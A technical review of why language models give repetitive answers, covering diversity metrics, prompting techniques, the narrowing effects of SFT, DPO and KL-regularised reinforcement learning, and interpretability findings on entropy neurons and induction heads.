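Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. "Name a gemstone" produced a fairly even mix, led by diamond at 30%. The phrase used in the norms, "a precious stone", produced diamond 88% of the time in a rerun with 44 models. A category's share therefore applies only to the prompt used, and the pattern over 96 prompts is better evidence than any single word.

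### Bad order and bad shape

If a model knows hundreds of trees, a higher temperature ought to bring them out. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models to explain why it often brings out nonsense instead. They use two scores. If V is the set of valid answers, then

Validity = Σ_{y in V} p(y)

Diversity = exp(H_V) / |V|

where |V| is the number of valid answers and H_V is the entropy of the distribution after discarding invalid answers and rescaling the rest. A model that always rolls a four has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1/6. The diversity score assumes that all valid answers should be equally likely, which is right for a die but debatable for trees.

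**Order miscalibration** occurs when some invalid tokens rank above some valid ones in probability. Top-p and similar methods then can't separate the two kinds.

Suppose the ranking at every step has eight valid tokens, then two invalid ones, then two more valid ones. Keeping only the top eight excludes the invalid tokens but also a fifth of the valid ones, while keeping all 12 includes every valid token and both invalid ones. Like the paper's analysis, the table assumes that the software is equally likely to pick each kept token.

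| Steps | Top 8 kept: valid texts still reachable | Top 12 kept: chance that a text is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.011% |

Normal sampling gives lower-ranked tokens less probability, so errors would build up more slowly in practice. The losses would still multiply.

The researchers looked for this problem in real text by forcing a model to use each candidate token in turn, letting it finish the text greedily, and having another model judge the result. In one story that began with "In", the 208th candidate produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which failed, but the 35,007th, "Darth", led to a good story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle.

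Judging errors probably exaggerate how much the model's ranking mixes valid and invalid tokens. The judge agreed with human labels 81% of the time, and if about a fifth of its labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking will appear mixed. The test with US states is cleaner because it needs no judge. The researchers told the software how many tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping that many top tokens gave perfect validity and diversity at the best temperature, because the model had ranked the valid tokens first. When the task was to produce random integers whose sum had to stay under a limit, knowing the number of valid tokens was not enough, which suggests that the model's ranking becomes a problem when the parts of an answer constrain each other.

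**Shape miscalibration** occurs when a few valid tokens have most of the probability and the other valid tokens have very little. It can occur even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Suppose ten digits are valid at each step and occupy the top ten ranks, but each token is only 63% as likely as the one ranked just above it. The digits together have a probability of 99%, but the effective number of choices among them is only 5.6. Doubling the temperature raises this number to 8.2 but also raises the chance of an invalid token from 1% to 10%.

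| Digits in the answer | Validity, original temperature | Diversity, original temperature | Validity, doubled temperature | Diversity, doubled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.00001 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, diversity must fall exponentially as sequences get longer for validity to stay high. When they tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on random digits, longer sequences did have a worse trade-off between validity and diversity.

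Outputs can remain varied even as the diversity score falls exponentially, because the score divides by the number of valid answers, which grows exponentially. A diversity of 0.003 for ten digits still corresponds to about 32 million equally likely sequences, so no user would notice a repeat. Uneven probabilities are a more serious problem in real models. Even for three digits, a few of Olmo's sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest.

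The answers "oak" and "serendipity" are only one or a few tokens long, so compounding can't explain them either. The shape of the distribution at one or two positions is enough to explain them.

### Asking for something unusual

Users who want variety often ask for it directly. When Parikh asked 44 models to "name an unusual fruit", they gave 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so the request mostly replaced one set of common answers with another.

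Forbidding the usual answer may have the same result, because the models also tend to agree on second choices. Of the condiments that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard.

Asking for several unrelated words at once helps more, though models still favour certain words. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a creativity test in which they had to name words as different from one another as possible. On average, 25.5% of a model's words came from its ten most frequent, a much milder concentration than in the census results. Still, "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the top 30 words in all three model families tested.

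### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to sample five responses from the full distribution in one call and give each a probability. Another version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

They argue that the model still collapses, but onto a different kind of output. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke. The most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a plausible distribution, which contains several. (They trace the original collapse to human raters' preference for familiar text, a cause that belongs with post-training.)

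With the same total number of responses, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. The gains were larger for more capable models.

In a test with US states, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote down probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (in nats or bits). When asked directly for a state, it kept returning California and Texas. The written probabilities are good evidence that the model can describe a broad distribution. However, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used an equal chance for every state as the target for the same task, so a model could match the web frequencies perfectly and still fail a request for a random state.

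None of these results shows that the next-token distribution became wider. Suppose a model asked for a list of five coffee jokes returns the same five in the same order every time. Twenty calls give 100 jokes, and if the distance between two jokes is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they differ, the average distance between pairs is 0.81. A direct request that always returned the same joke would score 0. The list prompt looks more diverse by this measure, but its output is just as predictable from one call to the next. The variety comes from within the list, where each joke makes a repeat of itself less likely.

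A simple check would be to compare only the first joke from each call. If the first jokes vary no more than direct answers do, any variety the method adds comes from later jokes in the list. Comparing whole lists would show whether those later jokes vary between calls or follow a fixed sequence.

Asking for a list, even without probabilities, also seems to account for much of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared requests for all the answers to a question, with and without probabilities. The table shows the percentage of valid answers each model gave when allowed up to 50 answers.

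| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List, requested in the prompt | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| List with probabilities, requested in the prompt | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| List, requested in the system message | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| List with probabilities, original Verbalized Sampling wording | 79.2 | 68.6 |

Adding probabilities helped Llama, especially in the system message, but did little or nothing for GPT-4o. For both models, the choice between the two kinds of prompt mattered more. Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilities essential and report that their method beat plain lists in creative writing, which, unlike these questions, doesn't have answers that can be counted. The benefit may therefore depend on the task.

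Asking for a list of responses has practical limits too. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) used Verbalized Sampling as a comparison method and found that stories shrank to a single sentence unless the prompt asked for about 400 words. One model wrote fewer responses than requested when the list was long. Zhang and colleagues also saw quality fall with long lists, so they spread the responses over several calls.

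Someone who needs one random answer can still use the list if ordinary software makes the choice. GPT-4o, for example, could state the 70/30 split that it failed to sample in the opening section's test, and a program could then draw A or B with those probabilities. *Gacha Decoding* discards the stated probabilities and uses only the responses, which gives a varied set but not a sample from the distribution that the model described.

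### Showing the model its earlier answers

When a user repeats a question in the same conversation, the model can see its earlier answers. Vo and colleagues asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one, shuffling any listed options each time. GPT-4o chose the number 7 about 10% of the time in the single conversation, compared with 70% in separate ones.

The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer that was most common in separate conversations, averaged over nine topics.

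| Type of question | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy fact | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Preference | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Hard fact | 0.68 | 0.39 |

They call the difference between the two columns the B-score and treat a high value as a sign of bias. If an answer stays common, as it does for easy facts and some preferences, they take it to reflect knowledge or a genuine preference. For example, when asked to vote in an imaginary election, GPT-4o chose Biden over Trump almost every time, even when the question was repeated in one conversation, but it split evenly when asked to pick one of the two names at random.

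The preference result could also arise because the model's earlier answers are part of the prompt. Someone who has just said that their favourite digit is 7 would normally say so again, while someone producing random digits would vary them. A steady answer could therefore show only that the model has kept to its first choice, even if that choice was arbitrary.

Equal frequencies over 30 turns don't prove that the distribution at each turn was wide. A model that counted from 0 to 9 three times would use every digit exactly 10% of the time with no uncertainty at any turn. All the pooled entropy would lie between contexts and none within them. Vo and colleagues describe the model as detecting that it has repeated 7 and picking another digit, which is closer to evening out the counts than to drawing each digit independently.

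The first turn has no history, so it doesn't change either. A thousand users who each ask for one digit will still mostly get 7.

The saved conversations could show how much of the effect is balancing. In 30 random digits, about one digit in ten should match the one before it, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of the ten digits never appears. If the model almost never repeats a digit back to back and almost never leaves one out, its answers are too even to be random. A more direct test would fix the conversation history and either measure the next-token distribution or sample the next turn many times.

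## What post-training contributes

GPT-4o's tendency to pick 7 when asked for a random digit was in the model before any user prompted it. Post-training is the main suspected cause of such tendencies, because base models usually give more varied answers to the same requests. Its stages can narrow the distribution in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to match the spread of its example responses, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning shift probability towards answers that score well.

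### Fine-tuning on uniform data

SFT lowers the model's average surprise at a set of example responses. If q(y) is the share of examples with response y and p(y) is the model's probability for it, the loss is

−Σ_y q(y) ln p(y) = H(q) + D_KL(q‖p)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, and the second is zero when p equals q. A model that fits its examples perfectly therefore has the same entropy as the examples.

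Suppose developers collect answers to "Name a tree" from several other models, called teachers, and each teacher always names one tree, different from the others'. A student model trained on these answers will have as many effective choices as there are teachers, even though every teacher is completely predictable.

Real datasets often contain only one response per prompt, so the model is seldom trained on several good answers to the same request. It has to generalise from similar prompts, and if the responses to those are all in one style, it can learn to use that style everywhere.

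### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning has no target spread to copy. Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, R(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant λ to the calculation. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

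R(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any two answers A and B, Z cancels out:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([R(A) − R(B)] / β)

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often, and their rewards are 0.8 and 0.7.

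| β | Odds in favour of the better joke | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.525 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

With a weak penalty, the model almost never produces a joke that is only slightly worse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues from this formula that lost diversity often results from the objective itself, not from a failure of the training algorithm. The paper gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, the odds in the table would have 44 digits.

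*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the two papers define collapse differently. Its proof correctly shows that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference still has a nonzero probability after training. That probability can be very small, though. In the last row of the table, a user would need about 22,000 requests, on average, to see the second joke.

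The penalty works against narrowing, since without it the better joke would have a probability of 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that probabilities end up proportional to rewards. With that change and no penalty, the two jokes would have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47.

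Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but its objective has the same kind of optimum, with rewards implied by its training pairs.

### A preference for typical text

A gap in reward need not reflect a gap in quality. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Verbalized Sampling, argue that human raters also prefer familiar text. They model the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

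plus a noise term. R_true is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the raters' bias towards text that a base model finds likely. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, this is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α is five times β, γ is 6, and two equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08.

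Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters on average found the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

The estimate shows a real association, but some of α could reflect quality. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a clearer response may be both easier to predict and more helpful.

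Another problem is that the estimate uses log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If the reward depends on the average per token, γ for an answer of N tokens is 1 + α/(Nβ). In the example above, γ would be 6 for a one-token answer but only 1.05 for a 100-token joke. The bias could then be a much better explanation for why models keep naming the same tree than for why they keep telling the same joke.

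### When several answers earn the same reward

A program that checks a mathematical answer usually gives every correct solution the same reward. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them, so the optimum keeps their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.45 and by method B with probability 0.05, and is wrong the rest of the time. With a very weak penalty, the optimum removes almost all the errors and gives A a probability of about 0.9 and B about 0.1, so A is still nine times as likely as B.

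In theory, then, equal rewards remove mistakes without narrowing the range of correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues still consider this a problem, because a rare method stays rare however small β is. They raise the reward for good but unlikely answers. In this example, B would need a bonus of β ln 9, or 0.22 when β is 0.1, to become as likely as A. They report that this approach increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

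Training may not follow the theory, however. If each answer has its own logit, one small step of reward maximisation changes that logit in proportion to

π(y) × [R(y) − average reward]

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for errors, the average reward in the example is 0.5. A's logit rises nine times as fast as B's, so the ratio of A to B grows. A KL penalty would eventually return the ratio to nine to one. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, so nothing restores the original ratio.

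Sampling adds to the problem because training can't directly reward an answer that the model didn't produce. An answer with probability 0.05 is missing from 66% of groups of eight samples.

These effects may help explain a pattern that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time before training, but afterward solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its single-attempt accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, while its average chance of success within 16 attempts falls from 99.7% to 50%. Li and colleagues point to the usual choice of KL divergence as a neglected cause and propose other divergences.

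### Thirteen Olmo 3 checkpoints

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much each stage matters in practice, using 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each and 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 and removed any written reasoning before comparing the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

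| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines use the same three methods, so the method alone can't explain why most of Think's loss came at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources.

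This fits the calculation with two and ten teachers, but the Think and Instruct lines are less separate than they appear in the table. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, so its 38% loss is what remained after a second round of fine-tuning had undone part of a 62% loss. In the median task, that second round recovered 40% of what Think had lost. The datasets also differed in more than the number of teachers, since Instruct's had no reasoning traces and included examples of calling software functions. An experiment that changed only the number of teachers would be a better test.

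The recovery shows that more training can widen a narrow distribution. It also means the similar final figures, 38% and 34%, aren't evidence of two independent routes to the same minimum.

DPO may have had little effect on Think because Think had little diversity left to lose. This is a simpler explanation than the one from Karouzos and colleagues, who say that DPO's gradient depends on the gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and that this gap is small in a model that is already narrow. But the implied reward is β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and the model equals its reference when DPO begins, so in both lines every gap starts at zero and every pair starts with the same weight.

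The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because these models had changed little in other ways. The one trained on mathematics got 49% of algebra problems right, compared with 50% for the base model, and the six RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think. A model that hasn't improved on its own training subject wouldn't be expected to narrow much either. The models may have shown so little improvement because the test prompts didn't match the training format and so didn't bring out what they had learned.

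A later version trained on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. Its programs were about as varied overall as the base model's, but the distance among correct programs was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model. The base model's figure is unreliable because it solved so few problems, but the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning can make correct answers less varied when it improves performance.

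### Removed errors and lost alternatives

The share of the lost diversity that was real narrowing, rather than the removal of errors, depends on the task. The table shows the drop in diversity among correct outputs as a share of the drop across all outputs, calculated from Karouzos and colleagues' published scores for the base model and the final Think and Instruct models.

| Task | Think | Instruct | Share given in the paper's text |
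|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70% | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH (algebra) | 71% | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH (geometry) | 71% | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65% | 62% | 38% |

The calculated shares are mostly somewhat higher than those in the text, perhaps because the text averages over other checkpoints, but the difference for MBPP is too large to explain that way. The text probably swapped the two parts, so that the 38% quoted in the opening section is actually the share due to removed errors. If so, most of the lost diversity on MBPP was real narrowing too. The exception is HumanEval, where only about 10% of Instruct's diversity loss remained among correct programs.

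Whether that two-thirds of the loss in mathematics is harmful depends on how the model is used. A student who wants one correct solution loses nothing if the model always uses the same method, but the loss matters more to someone who samples repeatedly. Majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its samples were also nearly identical.

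Comparing models at equal accuracy avoids the first problem. On algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as far apart as the Think model's, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Other training pipelines

Yang and colleagues compared post-training stages by measuring the branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. In models from RLHFlow, an open post-training project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it further to 2.17. It was also 2.17 after PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

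Khoriaty and colleagues measured diversity in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with their own metric, which is based on how well earlier answers predict the last one. They sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts and found that diversity fell at every post-training stage, including the last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Olmo 3's Think line, that same stage raised diversity slightly. SFT often reduces diversity the most, but the effect of each stage varies across models.

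Some of these comparisons may overstate SFT's share of the diversity loss. Yang and colleagues used chat templates for the post-trained models, and Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model raw prompts. The step from the base model to SFT can therefore change the prompt format as well as the weights, and the template alone can reduce diversity. The Olmo 3 comparison may have the same problem. The later steps, from SFT to DPO and from DPO to reinforcement learning, are easier to compare because all of those models can use the same template.

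RLHFlow also released a model trained with iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's own outputs and updates the reference. This model kept a higher branching factor than the one trained with ordinary DPO. If the rewards stay the same, the formula for the optimum predicts a lower branching factor, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again. In the example with two jokes, five rounds at β = 0.1 would give the same result as one round at 0.02, a probability of 0.993 for the better joke. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new preferences expose the model to answers it had neglected, which would mean that the rewards changed.

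### When own-text recognition depends on the role

Post-trained models have lower next-token entropy on text they wrote themselves than on other models' text. G. and Lindsey measured this difference at each training stage of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with the text in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or without a template.

| Stage | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
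|---|---|
| Base | About the same in all three formats |
| SFT | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
| DPO | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower in all three, with a wider gap, especially outside the assistant's turn |

After SFT, the effect appears only when the assistant's role marker is present. Preference training extends it to text without that marker. Neither stage trains the model on text it generates during training, so the effect doesn't require such training.

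However, each checkpoint's entropy was measured on its own outputs, so the text changed along with the weights. If DPO made the model's outputs more predictable, its entropy on them could fall in every format even if the model processed text as before. Measuring the SFT checkpoint's entropy on the DPO model's outputs would help to separate the effect of the text from that of the weights.

### Weights or prompt

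Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights and that changes at inference alone can't fix it. Yet Yun and colleagues increased variety without changing the weights, by removing the chat template. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity by asking for several answers with their probabilities, and they report gains from this prompt after every post-training stage they tested.

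The groups disagree partly because they removed different things. Karouzos and colleagues kept the chat template but inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so that Think models answered without reasoning first. Their test can show whether written reasoning narrows the final answer, but not whether the template does.

They also report that removing the reasoning restored diversity on no task, which doesn't match their results for summaries:

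| Dataset | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (forum posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 84% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 69% |
| XSum (news, one sentence) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 21% |

Some of this variety came from worse summaries. On TL;DR, a language model acting as judge preferred Think's summary to the reference 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. The base model's rate was 26%. On CNN/DailyMail, removing reasoning lowered the rate from 98% to 50%, but the base model's was 48%, so the model without reasoning regained most of the variety at about the base model's quality. On the other 12 tasks, diversity changed by less than 0.06 in either direction, which supports the narrower conclusion that written reasoning isn't the main cause.

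A model's weights determine an output distribution for every possible prompt, so narrowing can depend on both the weights and the prompt. Training can make the distribution very narrow after a chat template while changing it much less after a bare instruction. On this reading, the weights store the narrow response and the prompt triggers it.

Training seems to have given the template much of its influence. In G. and Lindsey's comparison of identical answers, formatting had a larger effect on the instruction-tuned model than on the base model. The SFT checkpoint's dependence on the assistant role also supports this interpretation. In the nudging experiment, however, a few supplied words narrowed even a base model's output distribution, so training may partly make an existing response easier to trigger.

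But the template can't be the only trigger. After DPO, the own-text effect no longer depends on the assistant's turn. With Zhang and colleagues' prompt, models still reach only about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and some of that diversity may be variety within a list rather than a wider distribution for each answer. Some of the variety gained by removing the template may also be errors.

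A decisive experiment would vary the training stage and the prompt format together. The table gives invented diversity scores for four possible outcomes.

| Explanation | Base, bare prompt | Base, template | Final model, bare prompt | Final model, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights narrow every format | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Template narrows every model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
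| Training makes the template a trigger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Training narrows both formats, the template more | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The existing evidence fits the last row best, but it comes from different models, tasks and measures. A single study could use the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of one Olmo 3 line and give each the same requests in every format. The bare prompt would need an opening that makes clear a reply should follow. The study should test each format with and without written reasoning. The researchers would also have to compare diversity only among acceptable answers.

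The third and fourth rows have different consequences for users. If the final model is as varied as the base model under a bare prompt, and its answers are still good, a user can recover the lost variety without retraining. If the final model stays narrower in every format, including requests for several answers, a better prompt can recover only part of the variety, and developers would have to change the training data or the reward to recover the rest.

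## Internal mechanisms that set the spread

Whether training or the prompt narrows the output distribution, the narrowing must happen somewhere in the network's calculations. Evidence about where it happens varies in strength. Researchers who can read a quantity such as entropy from a model's internal activity have found a correlation. They show causal influence if changing that activity also changes the output distribution. A complete account would trace every step from the text to the spread, well enough to predict how much a given prompt will narrow it.

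### From the hidden state to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each position in the text as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer adds to this state in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, made of units called neurons, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model divides the state by a measure of its overall size, a step known as normalisation, and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some learned constants, the logits are

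u = W (h / s)

where h is the final hidden state, s is its size and W is the matrix, called the unembedding.

Because s divides every logit, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the temperature, which flattens the distribution without reordering the tokens.

A network can use this to adjust its confidence. Suppose W turns one part of the hidden state into logits and ignores another part at right angles to it. The size s depends on both parts, so enlarging the ignored part shrinks all the logits. The table applies this to the "Name a tree" example from the opening section, with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

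| Size of the ignored part, relative to the other part | Factor applied to the logits | Equivalent temperature | Probability of "oak" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.539 | 1.13 |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.455 | 1.25 |

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons seem to do almost exactly this. Researchers studying GPT-2 had noticed final-layer neurons with very large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits, and named them entropy neurons. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably doing something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they operate. In the smallest GPT-2, the hidden state has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen of them to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dozen.

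To test whether neurons act through normalisation, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average value (mean ablation) and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the ablation with s held constant. Holding s constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the ablation's effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed which token was most likely.

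This is causal evidence that much of the effect passes through normalisation. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

A neuron that lowers confidence can still reduce the model's average loss. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 6, so the leading token has a probability of 0.9975. Halving the logits lowers this to 0.953. The loss then rises by 0.05 nats when the leading token is right and falls by 2.95 nats when it is wrong, so the average loss falls if the model is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues found that the strongest entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented large losses on confident mistakes.

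Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, approached the question from the other side by removing normalisation. They replaced s with a constant throughout GPT-2 models and briefly retrained them. In the medium-sized model, ablating the three main entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

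Mathematically, these neurons almost had to lose their effect, because a neuron that writes only to the unembedding's null space can't change the logits once s is fixed. The result shows that retraining didn't give them another function, but not how much of the overconfidence comes from losing their effect. Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too. The neurons' effect was also much weaker in a control model that had the same retraining but kept its normalisation.

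### Small directions that still matter

The unembedding's weakest directions affect next-token probabilities more than this account suggests. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, in ten base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each text, Xu replaced the final state's component in those directions with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the probabilities several times as much on average.

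The two measures disagree because most logits belong to implausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might be evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Changing the gap between those two logits by 1 shifts the split to 73/27, even if the other 100,000 logits don't change. Xu found that the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. Xu then replaced the component along these directions with the one from a text whose top prediction was the original text's runner-up. In almost every model, this shifted the odds towards the runner-up more than random swaps did.

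Xu held s constant, so these effects are separate from the rescaling that Stolfo and colleagues found. An entropy neuron could therefore both flatten the whole distribution and shift the balance between the top two tokens. Xu didn't test individual neurons, and the 5% band is wider than the 1% to 2% that Stolfo and colleagues used, so the size of that shift in entropy neurons is unknown.

### Token-frequency neurons

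Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change the spread by favouring or suppressing common words. In simplified form, such a neuron changes each logit by

Δu_i = c ln f_i

where f_i is the token's frequency in the training data and c depends on how active the neuron is. If c is 0.1, a word that is 1,000 times as frequent as another has its odds against that word doubled. These neurons can therefore change the order of the tokens, which pure rescaling can't do.

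Word frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the model's distribution was closer to the overall word frequencies when its entropy was high. This is only a correlation, but ablating certain final-layer neurons changed the distance between the two distributions. Cancelling the part of the output change that followed the frequency pattern reduced the neurons' effect on the loss, which is evidence that they affect the loss by shifting the output toward or away from word frequencies.

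Unexpectedly, one of these neurons raises entropy and brings the predictions closer to overall word frequencies by suppressing common words. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than their frequency justifies.

### How copying sharpens predictions

The repetition loops described earlier depend on a phrase becoming more likely once it is in the context. Induction heads are attention heads that have this effect. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Dr" and raises the probability of "Okafor". Researchers identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, then measuring how strongly each head, at each token in the copy, attends to the token that came next in the original sequence.

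When Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text, the smallest GPT-2's loss and entropy both fell sharply on the second copy. This doesn't show which parts of the network caused the drop. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence in *INTRYGUE*, using questions whose answers depend on a passage in the prompt. They chose correct answers that involved strong induction activity and ablated the five strongest induction heads. Entropy rose and the correct answer became less likely, and both changes were larger than when they ablated five random heads.

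Induction heads also activate entropy neurons, which partly counteract the sharpening. In the experiment with repeated text, Stolfo and colleagues capped the strongest entropy neuron at its average activity during the first copy. Entropy on the second copy then fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the distribution wider. When they forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level during the first copy.

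Kuleshova and colleagues found the same links in question answering. Ablating induction heads reduced the activity of entropy neurons, and ablating entropy neurons reduced entropy. This suggests that the heads raise entropy through these neurons, but their sharpening effect must be larger, because ablating the heads raises entropy overall. To measure the opposing effect precisely, a researcher could ablate the heads while keeping the entropy neurons at their original activity.

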